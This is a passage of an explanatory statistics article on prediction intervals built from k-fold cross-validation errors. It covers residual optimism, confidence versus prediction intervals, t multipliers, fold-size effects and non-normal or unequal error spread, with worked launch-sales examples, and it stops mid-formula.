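# Prediction intervals from k-fold cross-validation errors

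## Point forecasts, held-out errors and what an interval covers

A point forecast is a single predicted value for an outcome not yet seen. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Forecasters often build this interval using k-fold cross-validation. They split past data into k parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the other parts, and use the errors to estimate how far the real forecast might be from the outcome.

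Suppose a manufacturer is about to launch a product and has records of 100 earlier launches, each with the first month's sales and some facts known beforehand, such as price and advertising budget. A regression on those records gives a forecast of 500 units. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses a similar case to explain that a single number is not enough, because it gives no indication of its accuracy and the sales manager still has to choose a stock level that balances inventory costs against unmet demand. The manufacturer needs an upper bound that sales will stay below with, say, 95% probability. To set one, it needs to know how large the model's errors are on launches that were not used to fit it.

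### Why errors on the fitting data are too small

The easiest errors to compute are the actual sales minus the model's fitted value for each of the 100 launches. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* calls these differences residuals, or training-set errors. In a least-squares regression with an intercept, they always average zero, so they cannot show whether the model will forecast too low on new cases. They also understate the size of errors on new cases, because the fitting procedure chose the coefficients that make them small.

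*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) gives a general proof for any procedure that picks the model with the lowest average squared error on its sample. Call the sample $S$ and the chosen model $\hat f_S$. Now imagine a second sample $S'$ of the same size from the same population, with its own chosen model $\hat f_{S'}$. Write $L_S$ for average squared error on $S$ and $L_P$ for expected squared error on a new case. Then

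$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(\hat f_S)] \le \mathbb{E}[L_S(\hat f_{S'})] = \mathbb{E}[L_P(\hat f_{S'})] = \mathbb{E}[L_P(\hat f_S)].$$

The inequality holds because $\hat f_S$ is the best model on $S$ by construction. The first equality holds because $S$ is fresh data for $\hat f_{S'}$, and the last because the two samples come from the same population. The gap appears even if nothing about the world changes between fitting and forecasting. The statistician Bradley Efron called this gap "optimism", according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021).

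How big is the gap? Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, derive results that give its exact size in one clean case: a correct linear model with $p$ predictors, fitted by least squares to $n$ observations, with normally distributed predictors and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n-p}{n} \ \text{ on the fitting data, and } \ \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1} \ \text{ on new data.}$$

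Suppose the noise in launch sales has a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual values scatter around their mean, of 20 units. With 100 launches and 10 predictors, the typical error, taken as the square root of the expected mean squared error, is 19.0 units on the fitting data and 21.1 on new launches. That gap is tolerable, but with 50 predictors the figures are 14.1 and 28.4, and a bound based on residuals would be about half as far from the forecast as it should be. In both cases the noise level of 20 lies between the two figures. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives the same ordering for a broader class of regression models.

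Part of the gap comes from each observation pulling its own fitted value towards itself. If fresh outcomes arrived at exactly the old predictor values, the expected optimism would be

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat f(x_i)),$$

which equals $2\sigma^2 p/n$ for least squares. With 50 predictors and 100 launches this lifts the expected squared error from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $1.5\sigma^2$. The rest of the rise, to about $2.0\sigma^2$, occurs because new launches also bring new predictor values, at which the fitted coefficients are less reliable.

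All this assumes a correct model and a stable population, but neither is certain in practice. According to Chatfield, errors on new data typically have a much larger variance than residuals, partly because the model may be wrong or the underlying process may change.

### One held-out error per observation

Cross-validation removes the optimism by never testing a model on an observation that helped to fit it. For $n$ observations $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the predictors and $y_i$ the outcome, the steps are:

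1. Shuffle the observations and divide them into $k$ folds of $n/k$ each.
2. Set fold $j$ aside and fit the model to everything else. Call the result $\hat f^{(-j)}$.
3. Predict each observation in fold $j$ with that model and record the held-out error $e_i = y_i - \hat f^{(-j)}(x_i)$.
4. Do the same for every other fold, which yields $n$ held-out errors, one per observation.
5. Fit the model once more, to all $n$ observations. This refitted model makes the actual forecast.

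The manufacturer with 100 launches and $k = 10$ therefore fits eleven models, ten on 90 launches each and the refitted one on all 100. Ten folds is a common choice, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani use it in all the numerical experiments in *Cross-validation* (2021). Setting $k = n$ gives leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold holds a single observation.

A forecaster can keep the $n$ errors separate or summarize them. The average of the $e_i^2$ over all observations is the usual cross-validation estimate of squared prediction error. The same average within one fold, or its square root, is a fold score, and many software packages report only the $k$ fold scores. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) explains that the reason to use all the folds is that averaging over them gives an estimate with lower variance than a single split does.

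For least squares the leave-one-out correction has a closed form, which makes it easy to see what holding out does. Rosset and Tibshirani quote the identity

$$y_i - \hat f^{(-i)}(x_i) = \frac{y_i - \hat f(x_i)}{1 - h_{ii}},$$

where $h_{ii}$, the leverage of observation $i$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly $y_i$ influences its own fitted value. The leverages average $p/n$. With 10 predictors and 100 launches, a typical residual grows by about a ninth when the observation is held out. With 50 predictors it roughly doubles.

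Held-out errors, by contrast, usually overstate the refitted model's error slightly, because the fold models learn from fewer observations. In the 50-predictor example, models fitted to 90 launches have a typical error of 30.2 units on new data, compared with 28.4 for the model fitted to all 100. With 10 predictors, the difference is about a tenth of a unit. A bound based on held-out errors is therefore slightly too cautious.

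The refitted model has no held-out errors because it was trained on every observation, so the fold models' errors must be used in place of the errors it will make. The $n$ errors are also not independent, since any two of the ten fold models share 80 of their 90 training launches. This dependence matters little for some targets and a great deal for others.

### The next outcome, a coming batch and the expected error

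"How wrong might the model be?" can mean several things, and the manufacturer might reasonably ask any of these:

- How many units will this launch sell? The target is one future outcome.
- How large will the squared error be on average over the next 20 launches? The target is the average of 20 future quantities.
- What is the model's expected squared error over the whole population of possible launches? The target is a fixed number that nobody knows.

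The next outcome and the batch average have not happened yet, so each needs a prediction interval. The expected error needs a confidence interval, which is a range meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity. Chatfield likewise distinguishes a future value, which is still random when the forecaster makes the forecast, from a parameter, which is not. However, some forecasting texts call both ranges confidence intervals, and people often refer to an "upper confidence bound" on sales when they mean an upper prediction bound.

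The confusion is serious because the two intervals use different measures of spread. The standard deviation of the held-out errors measures how much single errors vary, while the standard error measures how much their average would vary from one sample to another. For $n$ independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, so with 100 launches it is a tenth of the standard deviation. Suppose the errors are normal and centred on zero, and the manufacturer puts its "95%" upper bound 1.645 standard errors above the forecast instead of the correct 1.645 standard deviations. Sales will stay below that bound only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the forecast itself.

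A simpler problem, with no predictors at all, shows how the targets relate. Given $n$ independent, normally distributed measurements with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the interval for the mean of $m$ further measurements as

$$\bar x \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac1n + \frac1m},$$

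with $t$ a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated $s$ from the data. The $1/n$ reflects uncertainty about the population mean, and the $1/m$ reflects the luck of the coming batch. Setting $m = 1$ gives the interval for the next single outcome. As $m$ grows without limit the $1/m$ vanishes, and what remains is the confidence interval for the population mean.

*Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) analyzes 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore powder that NIST sells as a reference material. The measurements have a mean of 67.10% and a standard deviation of 0.47. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over all units runs from 66.85 to 67.35. But a customer receives a single unit, and the 95% prediction interval for that unit runs from 66.07 to 68.14, about four times as wide. The table uses the formula above to extend the example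 to a batch of four units and to a hypothetical sample 100 times as large with the same standard deviation.

| Target | Half-width, 16 measurements | Half-width, 1,600 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all units | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Average of the next 4 units | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Next single unit | 1.03 | 0.92 |

With more data, the interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, but the interval for the next unit barely narrows, because units differ from one another however many we measure.

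The same is true of forecasting models, except that extra data also improves the model, so the interval for the next outcome narrows until only the noise is left. In the 50-predictor launch example, the typical error on new data falls from 28.4 units with 100 launches to 20.5 with 1,000, and it can never fall below 20. The confidence interval for the expected squared error keeps shrinking as launches are added. A manufacturer with data on a huge number of past launches could therefore know its model's expected error almost perfectly and still be unable to say whether the next launch will sell 480 units or 520.

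"Expected error" can mean two things. Bates and colleagues distinguish $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$, the expected error of the model in hand, from $\mathrm{Err}$, the average of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ over all the training sets of the same size that the population might have produced. Someone about to use a particular model cares about $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$, but cross-validation is better viewed as an estimate of $\mathrm{Err}$. For least squares with normal noise of constant variance, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ once the predictor values are fixed. This is because $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ depends on the outcomes only through the fitted coefficients, the cross-validation estimate depends on the outcomes only through the residuals, and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this model. So, for given predictor values, an unusually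 good cross-validation score is no evidence that the fitted coefficients are better than usual.

### Nominal level and coverage

An interval's nominal level is the probability attached to it, such as 95%. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains its target. A 95% interval that contains the outcome in 88% of cases has a coverage of 88%. Most of the evidence on cross-validation bounds consists of comparisons between nominal level and coverage.

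A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability beyond each end. A one-sided 95% interval with an upper bound leaves all 5% above the bound, so the bound can be lower. For the next unit of iron ore, the one-sided 95% bound is 67.95, compared with 68.14 for the top of the two-sided interval. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a 97.5% upper bound, which is more conservative than necessary if the decision requires only 95%.

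The coverage level applies to one outcome at a time. Chatfield warns that if a forecaster computes a separate 95% interval for each month of a year, the chance that at least one month's outcome falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If the misses were independent, that chance would be 46%.

In the classical view, as Stoudt and colleagues explain, the level describes how the procedure performs over many samples and is not a guarantee about the interval from any one sample. For example, the prediction interval for iron extends 1.03 either side of the sample mean. Assume for simplicity that the sample mean equals the true mean. The interval will then contain about 91% of future units if the true standard deviation is 0.6 and the 16 measurements happened to fall unusually close together, but about 99% if the true standard deviation is 0.4. Both standard deviations are compatible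 with the data. The 95% is an average over possible datasets, some of which give intervals that are too narrow and others intervals that are too wide.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on intervals that need no assumption about the shape of the errors, formally distinguishes marginal from training-conditional coverage. Marginal coverage is the probability that the interval contains the next outcome when both the training data and the outcome are random. Training-conditional coverage is the same probability with the training data fixed. The manufacturer has a single archive of 100 launches, so it would prefer a training-conditional guarantee, which is harder to get. A method could have 90% marginal coverage if its intervals always contained the next outcome for nine datasets in ten and never did for the tenth. Angelopoulos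 and colleagues prove that one well-known method with guaranteed marginal coverage can come very close to this. In the case they construct, at a 90% level and with a large sample, roughly one dataset in ten yields an interval that never contains the next outcome. The case is deliberately contrived, and they note that the method may well behave properly with the error measures people use in practice, but the marginal guarantee alone does not rule such a case out.

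## Calculating an upper bound from fold errors

The usual upper bound is the refitted model's forecast plus a multiple of the spread of the held-out errors. Write $\bar e$ for the mean of the $n$ held-out errors, $s$ for their standard deviation and $\hat f(x_{\text{new}})$ for the forecast. The one-sided 95% bound is then

$$U = \hat f(x_{\text{new}}) + \bar e + 1.645\,s.$$

In *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) give a formula of this form for time series. They collect errors by forecasting from successive stretches of past data instead of using shuffled folds, but the arithmetic is the same.

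The idea dates to at least 1971, when, according to Chatfield, Williams and Goodman used held-out errors to set intervals for the number of business telephone lines in service. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, wrote that their procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since, and measured the spread of errors on the fitting data instead. With normal multipliers, 95% intervals calculated this way contained only 79.1% of later observations across 111 series. Gardner explained that the errors were not normal and that later errors were larger than those on the fitting data. Using held-out errors partly corrects the second problem, and computers now do the tedious calculations.

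### The steps and their assumptions

1. Collect the $n$ held-out errors and keep their signs. Treating them as a sample of the error to come assumes that future errors will be like past ones.
2. Average them to get $\bar e$. Many forecasters skip this step and use zero, which assumes that the model forecasts neither too high nor too low on average.
3. Compute their standard deviation $s$. Using the same $s$ for every forecast assumes that errors scatter equally widely whatever the predictor values.
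4. Refit the model to all $n$ observations and make the forecast. Attaching the fold models' errors to this forecast assumes that the refitted model errs about as much as they do.
5. Add $\bar e + 1.645\,s$. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so this step assumes that the errors have a normal shape. A two-sided 95% interval runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of $\hat f(x_{\text{new}}) + \bar e$.

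The formula does not require a good forecasting model, though a poor one produces a wide interval. Lee and Scholtes prove that if a series is stationary and ergodic (its statistical behaviour does not change over time and can be learned from a long enough record) and the errors are normally distributed, the coverage of their interval approaches the nominal level as the sample grows, whatever model is used. They advise removing trends and seasonal patterns first, because these make a series non-stationary. In their simulations and tests, the intervals were fairly robust for forecasts up to ten steps ahead once the sample exceeded 120 observations.

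They also use a small example to show what the mean and the spread of the errors each contribute. Suppose outcomes scatter around a fixed level $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and the model's forecasts scatter around $\mu + b$ with variance $\sigma_b^2$, so that they are too high by $b$ on average. The errors then have mean $-b$ and variance $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Adding the mean error corrects the interval for the bias, and the larger variance widens it to allow for the scatter in the forecasts. The textbook chapter *Residual diagnostics* also corrects for bias by adding the mean error to every forecast.

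Unequal spread is harder to fix because average coverage can be right even when coverage is wrong in parts of the range. *Conformal inference for regression models*, a tutorial for the tidymodels statistical software packages, simulates outcomes whose noise has a standard deviation of $0.2\,|x|$, with the predictor $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. A 90% interval of nearly constant width contained 90.1% of new outcomes, but it was too wide in some regions and too narrow in others. The noise formula implies that any constant-width interval with 90% coverage overall will contain only about two thirds of outcomes at the ends of the range and practically all of them near the middle. If small and large product launches differ in this way, a manufacturer whose intervals have the right average coverage could still run out of stock far too often on the large ones.

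Normality matters more here than it does for a confidence interval. An average of many errors is close to normal even when the single errors are not, so a large sample makes a confidence interval for the average reliable. A large sample does not correct for non-normal errors in an interval for the next outcome, because sample size has no effect on the distribution of a single future observation, as lecture notes from WPI (Worcester Polytechnic Institute) point out. When errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, 1.645 can be the wrong multiplier however many errors the forecaster has.

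### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer forecasts sales of 100 units for a new product. It has 100 earlier launches in five folds of 20, and its software reports only a root mean squared error (RMSE) for each fold: 6.0, 7.1, 8.0, 8.6 and 9.7 units. Because the folds are equal in size, the pooled value is the square root of the average squared score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.0^2 + 7.1^2 + 8.0^2 + 8.6^2 + 9.7^2}{5}} = \sqrt{63.69} = 7.98.$$

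If the folds differ in size, each squared score needs a weight proportional to its fold's size. If the errors centre on zero, 7.98 is also their standard deviation, and the upper bound is $100 + 1.645 \times 7.98 = 113.1$. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 84.4 to 115.6.

The five scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and their average has a standard error of $1.41/\sqrt5 = 0.63$. Software often prints one of these next to the average score, where it is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the forecast. If the true errors are normal with a standard deviation of 7.98, the three choices give very different bounds.

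| Number used as the spread | Value | Upper bound | Outcomes below the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | 7.98 | 113.1 | 95% |
| Standard deviation of the fold scores | 1.41 | 102.3 | 61% |
| Standard error of their average | 0.63 | 101.0 | 55% |

The forecast with nothing added would have 50% of outcomes below it, so the last bound is hardly a bound at all.

A milder mistake is to average the five RMSEs, which gives 7.88, instead of averaging their squares. *Calculate RMSE from cross-validation results*, a piece of statistical code, offers both methods and averages the RMSEs by default. In this example the choice makes almost no difference, lowering the bound to 113.0 and its coverage to 94.8%. But the average of the RMSEs cannot exceed the pooled RMSE, and the shortfall grows as folds get smaller. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold's RMSE is the absolute value of a single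 error. For normal errors, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a "95%" bound based on it would have about 91% coverage.

Fold RMSEs also can't be used to detect bias, because squaring removes the sign of each error. Suppose sales had exceeded the held-out forecasts by 3 units on average. The standard deviation of the errors around that mean would be $\sqrt{63.69 - 9} = 7.40$, and the correct bound would be $100 + 3 + 1.645 \times 7.40 = 115.2$. If sales had instead fallen short by 3 units on average, the correct bound would be 109.2. The fold RMSEs would be the same in both cases, so the calculated bound would still be 113.1. It would cover about 91% of outcomes in the first case and 99% in the second. A forecaster who can get the individual errors should use them instead of the fold RMSEs.

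The first simulation in the tidymodels tutorial provides a check on data with constant spread. It fits a neural network to 1,000 points with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2. Ten-fold cross-validation gives an RMSE of 0.199 with a standard error of 0.00477. By the normal formula, a two-sided 90% interval has length $2 \times 1.645 \times 0.199 = 0.65$. The tutorial instead uses CV+, which combines each held-out error with the prediction of the fold model that produced it and does not assume normal errors. The CV+ interval has the same length to two decimals and contained 89.4% of 10,000 new outcomes. An interval based on the standard error would be 0.016 long and contain about 3%.

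### What the spread of fold scores measures

The standard deviation of the fold scores, 1.41, measures how much the RMSE varies between batches of 20 launches. Chance could explain most of that variation. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the RMSE of a batch of $m$ errors has a standard deviation of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 1.26 for $\sigma = 7.98$ and $m = 20$. The observed 1.41 is close to that, so these five scores are little evidence that the model works better on some groups of launches than on others.

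The same formula shows why 1.41 cannot be used as the uncertainty of a forecast. If the manufacturer had divided the same 100 launches into 20 folds of five, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 2.5, even though the launches and their sales were the same. With 10,000 launches in five folds of 2,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.13. A bound based on that figure would be 0.2 units above the forecast, but actual sales would still differ from the forecast by about 8 units.

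The standard error, 0.63, estimates how far the average score of 7.88 might be from the expected score over repeated samples. It hardly depends on the number of folds. With normal, independent errors, the formula gives 0.56 for both five folds of 20 and 20 folds of five, because the average uses 100 errors either way. A manufacturer needs a figure like this to decide whether to trust the model at all, or whether to prefer it to another. But the usual calculation makes it too small, because it treats the fold scores as independent even though the fold models share most of their training data. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), nominal 95% confidence intervals built from such standard errors contained their proper target, the model's average performance, only 55% of the time.

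### Small samples and Student's t

The multiplier 1.645 is correct if the forecaster knows the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and nearly correct if both are estimated from many errors. Oracle's Predictor software uses this method, assuming normal errors, and calls the resulting range a confidence interval. Its documentation describes the method as reasonably accurate when there is enough historical data. A short derivation shows how much is enough.

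Suppose the $n$ past errors and the next one, $e_{n+1}$, are independent draws from the same normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference $e_{n+1} - \bar e$ then has mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac1n\right).$$

Dividing the difference by $s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ gives a quantity that follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) derives prediction intervals from this fact in a few lines. For the next outcome, the one-sided upper bound becomes

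$$U = \hat f(x_{\text{new}}) + \bar e + t_{n-1,\,0.95}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac1n},$$

with $t_{n-1,\,0.95}$ the point that a t variable stays below 95% of the time. EnvStats' *Compute the Value of K for a Prediction Interval*, a manual page from a package for environmental statistics, combines the t value and the square root into a single multiplier.

| Independent errors | One-sided 95% multiplier | Two-sided 95% multiplier | Coverage of the one-sided bound with 1.645 |
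|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 3.04 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.37 | 92% |
| 20 | 1.77 | 2.14 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.99 | 95% |

Most of the increase at small $n$ allows for the chance that $s$ is too low. With five errors, $s$ is below 60% of the true standard deviation about one time in six. For a forecast of 100 and an estimated standard deviation of 7.98, the upper bound would be 118.6 if the estimate came from five errors and 115.3 if it came from ten. For the manufacturer's 100 errors, the bound is about 113.3, compared with 113.1 without the correction. Chatfield considers the switch from normal to t multipliers unimportant except for series shorter than about 20 observations, where doubts about the model itself are likely to matter more.

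In the lecture notes from WPI, a researcher measures blood sugar in four diabetic rats with an artificial pancreas and gets 266, 149, 161 and 220, with a mean of 199 and a standard deviation of 54.4. The 95% prediction interval for another rat is 199 ± 194, or about 5 to 393, so the four measurements give very little information about a fifth. Using 1.96 standard deviations instead would give a margin of only 107 either side of the mean.

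A bound that must hold for several outcomes at once needs a larger multiplier still. EnvStats' *Prediction Interval for a Normal Distribution* uses 12 background measurements of arsenic in groundwater at a landfill, with a mean of 27.5 parts per billion and a standard deviation of 17.1. For one further measurement, the multiplier is 1.87 and the upper bound is 59.5. But inspectors need to check all four of the next year's measurements for suspiciously high values. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally among the four raises the multiplier to 2.70 and the bound to 73.7. The highest of the four was 48.0.

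The $n$ in these formulas is the number of errors, which is usually much larger than the number of folds. The manufacturer has 100 errors from five folds, so its multiplier for the next launch is 1.67. The five fold scores can be used to bound the RMSE, but not sales. If the scores are independent and normal, the RMSE of a sixth fold, made up of the next 20 launches, should stay below $7.88 + 2.34 \times 1.41 = 11.2$ units with 95% probability, where 2.34 is the multiplier for five observations. The corresponding upper confidence bound for the expected score is $7.88 + 2.13 \times 0.63 = 9.2$, where 2.13 is the t value for four degrees of freedom.

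In some forecasting software the number of errors really is as small as the number of folds. One method in ETNA, an open-source library for time series, takes one error per fold at each step ahead, averages their squares and applies normal multipliers to the square root. The library's forecasting function uses three folds unless the user asks for more, as the documentation for ETNA shows. With three independent normal errors centred on zero, a "95%" interval of this kind would contain the outcome about 86% of the time. The correct multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. (No $\sqrt{1+1/n}$ is necessary in this case, because the method takes the mean error to be zero and does not estimate it.)

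All these multipliers assume independent errors. In cross-validation, the held-out errors are not quite independent because the training sets overlap, so the t formula is an approximation.

### Fold models learn from less data

The bound is usually a little too high because each fold model is fitted to only $1 - 1/k$ of the data (80% with five folds, 90% with ten). The excess depends on $k$ and the forecasting model.

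The effect is tiny for a very simple forecast. If the forecast is the average of $n$ past outcomes, its error variance is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. A fold model averages only $n(1-1/k)$ outcomes, so its error variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{(k-1)\,n}\right).$$

With ten outcomes and five folds, the standard deviation of the held-out errors is about 1% larger than that of the refitted forecast's error. With 100 outcomes, it is about 0.1% larger.

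Models that estimate many coefficients lose more accuracy. The least-squares formula of Rosset and Tibshirani gives typical errors on new launches for different choices of $k$, again with 100 launches and a noise standard deviation of 20 units.

| Folds | Launches per fold model | Typical error, 10 predictors | Typical error, 50 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 22.4 | infinite |
| 5 | 80 | 21.4 | 33.0 |
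| 10 | 90 | 21.2 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 95 | 21.2 | 29.2 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| Refitted model | 100 | 21.1 | 28.4 |

With 10 predictors, five or more folds are fine. With 50 predictors and five folds, the bound is 16% further above the forecast than it should be, and a nominal 95% bound covers roughly 97% of outcomes. Ten folds reduce the excess to 6%. Two folds don't work, because a regression with 50 coefficients can fit 50 launches exactly, including their noise, and its expected squared error on new launches is infinite.

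More folds therefore bring the fold models closer to the refitted one, but they take more computing time because a forecaster has to fit $k + 1$ models. 100 launches yield 100 held-out errors for estimating the spread, whatever $k$ is.

The mismatch usually makes the interval conservative, but this isn't guaranteed. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a procedure that forecasts 0 when it has an even number of training observations and 1 when it has an odd number. Suppose every outcome is 0, and there are 15 observations in five folds of three. Each fold model is trained on 12 observations and forecasts 0, so every held-out error is zero. The refitted model is trained on all 15 and forecasts 1, so the interval is the single point 1 and never contains the outcome. They call the example highly degenerate, and no one would use such a procedure, but it shows that the held-out errors bound the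 refitted model's error only if the extra data does not make the model behave very differently.

Lee and Scholtes avoid the mismatch in their time-series version by training every model on the same amount of data. Each past forecast uses the most recent $w$ observations available at the time, and so does the final one. The drawback is that the final forecast ignores all older observations.

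## When forecast errors are not normally distributed

Non-normality has little effect on the accuracy of a confidence interval for a model's average error when there are many independent errors with finite variance, because the central limit theorem makes their average close to normal. Its effect on the accuracy of a bound on the next outcome depends on the shape of the error distribution and the level of the bound.

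### One error and the average of many

Suppose sales usually fall a little short of the forecast but occasionally exceed it by a wide margin. A simple model of this is an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero. With errors measured in standard deviations, the probability that the next one stays below $u$ is

$$1 - e^{-(1+u)} \quad \text{for } u \ge -1.$$

This gives 92.9% coverage at the normal 95% multiplier of 1.645 and 96.4% at the normal 99% multiplier of 2.33. Sales therefore exceed the 99% bound about once in 28 launches, rather than once in 100.

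A two-sided interval can hide the problem. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast contains 94.8% of these outcomes, close to the nominal 95%, but every miss is above the interval because no error can be more than one standard deviation below zero. A manufacturer that stocks up to the top of the interval expects to run out 2.5% of the time but runs out 5.2% of the time.

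A nominal 95% upper bound has 94.5% coverage for the average of 100 such errors and 94.9% for the average of 10,000. Coverage for the next outcome stays at 92.9% even if the forecaster knows the mean and standard deviation of the errors exactly.

The finite-variance condition can also fail, and squared errors can violate it even when the errors themselves do not. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) describes heavy tails by a tail index $\kappa$. Doubling a large error threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by about $2^\kappa$, and the variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2. Squaring an error halves its index. Errors from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom have an index of 3, so their variance is finite, but their squares have an index of 1.5, so the variance of the squares is infinite. For these errors, the central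 limit theorem applies to the model's average error but not to its mean squared error, which cross-validation usually reports.

When the variance is infinite, the usual methods remain unreliable even with more data. In simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, a standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, designed to reject wrongly 5% of the time, did so up to 70% of the time, whatever the sample size. They recommend computing the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and taking the cut-off from those values instead of from the normal distribution. For risk forecasts of emerging-market exchange rates, the standard test favoured one elaborate model over all nine of its competitors, but the corrected test did not find simple rolling-window forecasts significantly worse.

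### Skewed and heavy-tailed errors

Heavy tails affect a bound on the next outcome differently from skewness. If errors follow the same t distribution with three degrees of freedom, their 95% point is 1.36 standard deviations above zero and their 99% point is 2.62, compared with 1.645 and 2.33 for a normal distribution. The normal bound is therefore too high at 95% and too low at 99%, and the two bounds match at about the 98% level. A few very large errors inflate the standard deviation, while most errors are smaller than a normal distribution with that standard deviation would imply.

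The table applies these shapes to the manufacturer's forecast of 100 units. The standard deviation is 7.98 in every row, so the normal formula always gives bounds of 113.1 and 118.6.

| Shape of the errors | Correct 95% bound | Coverage of 113.1 | Correct 99% bound | Coverage of 118.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 113.1 | 95% | 118.6 | 99% |
| Exponential, long tail above the forecast | 115.9 | 92.9% | 128.8 | 96.4% |
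| Exponential, long tail below the forecast | 107.6 | 100% | 107.9 | 100% |
| t with three degrees of freedom | 110.8 | 96.7% | 120.9 | 98.6% |

At 95%, the calculated margin is only modestly off, even for these rather extreme shapes. At 99% it is further off, and in the first exponential case the correct margin is more than 1.5 times the calculated one. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a good deal of non-normality with a 90% or 95% bound, but not with a 99% bound.

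Real forecast errors often have heavy tails. In *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, Harvey and Newbold (2000) studied individual forecasters in a long-running US survey who had at least 30 recorded forecasts. The kurtosis of their errors, which would be 3 for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails, averaged about 6.5 or more for inflation and GDP growth and about 4.5 for unemployment and short-term interest rates. The kurtosis for inflation and growth roughly matches that of a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose 95% and 99% points are 1.56 and 2.61 standard deviations. Inflation and unemployment errors were also skewed, in opposite directions.

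Errors from a single model can be normally distributed at some times and not at others. In *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Danner and de Meer (2026) forecast the hourly output of two US solar power systems a day ahead. For the Nevada system, tests rejected a normal distribution for every hour from about 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., but not for the hours around dawn and dusk. A t distribution did much better on the same tests. However, plots showed that it fitted the centre of the errors but not the tails, which an upper bound depends on.

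Departures from normality were milder for consumer goods. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, examined four years of forecasts for 153 products of one company. A test rejected normality for 30.7% of the products, and only 8.5% had errors that were even moderately skewed. In nearly all of those, the long tail was on the side where sales fell short of the forecast, which makes a normal upper bound too high. These figures probably understate the non-normality of single-week errors, because each error was a total over four weeks, and adding errors together brings the total closer to normal. The 153 products also exclude 21 whose calculated safety stock, the reserve held against unexpected demand, exceeded a month's sales.

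Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, compared ways of attaching uncertainty to US government projections of 18 energy quantities, with only about 30 years of past projections available. Normal distributions, fitted either to past errors or to the variability of past values, scored best for most quantities, while the raw distribution of past errors rarely did. Part of that advantage arose because the normal distributions were centred on the official projection, while the raw errors carried over a past bias that mostly did not persist. With so few errors, though, a simple shape that is slightly wrong can score better than a flexible one estimated from a handful of extreme cases. Kaack and colleagues warn that a normal distribution might underestimate the chance of extreme events, which occur frequently in energy forecasting.

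### When some cases are harder to predict than others

Errors can be perfectly normal for each kind of case and still give a bad bound if their spread differs. Suppose half of the manufacturer's launches are extensions of existing products, with an error standard deviation of 4 units, and half are new kinds of product, with a standard deviation of 10. The pooled standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 10^2}{2}} = 7.62,$$

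so the pooled 95% bound is 12.5 units above the forecast. It covers about 99.9% of the extensions and 89.5% of the new kinds of product. Overall coverage is still 94.7%. The correct margins are 6.6 and 16.4 units.

The pooled errors in this example have a kurtosis of 4.6, similar to that of the unemployment forecasts in Harvey and Newbold's data, although neither group in the example has heavy tails on its own. Switching to a heavier-tailed distribution could correct the overall coverage, but it would still give both groups the same margin. According to Lee and Scholtes, the major limitation of intervals based on pooled past errors is that they do not depend on the predictors for the case at hand.

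This problem was more common than non-normality among the 153 consumer products. Tests found that the spread of the errors depended on the size of the forecast for 47.1% of them. The company already set its safety stock in proportion to forecast sales, but this assumes the same proportional relationship for every product. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues instead estimate the relationship product by product. With $F$ as the forecast, they set the scale of the error to

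$$s(F) = \sqrt{\omega + \beta F},$$

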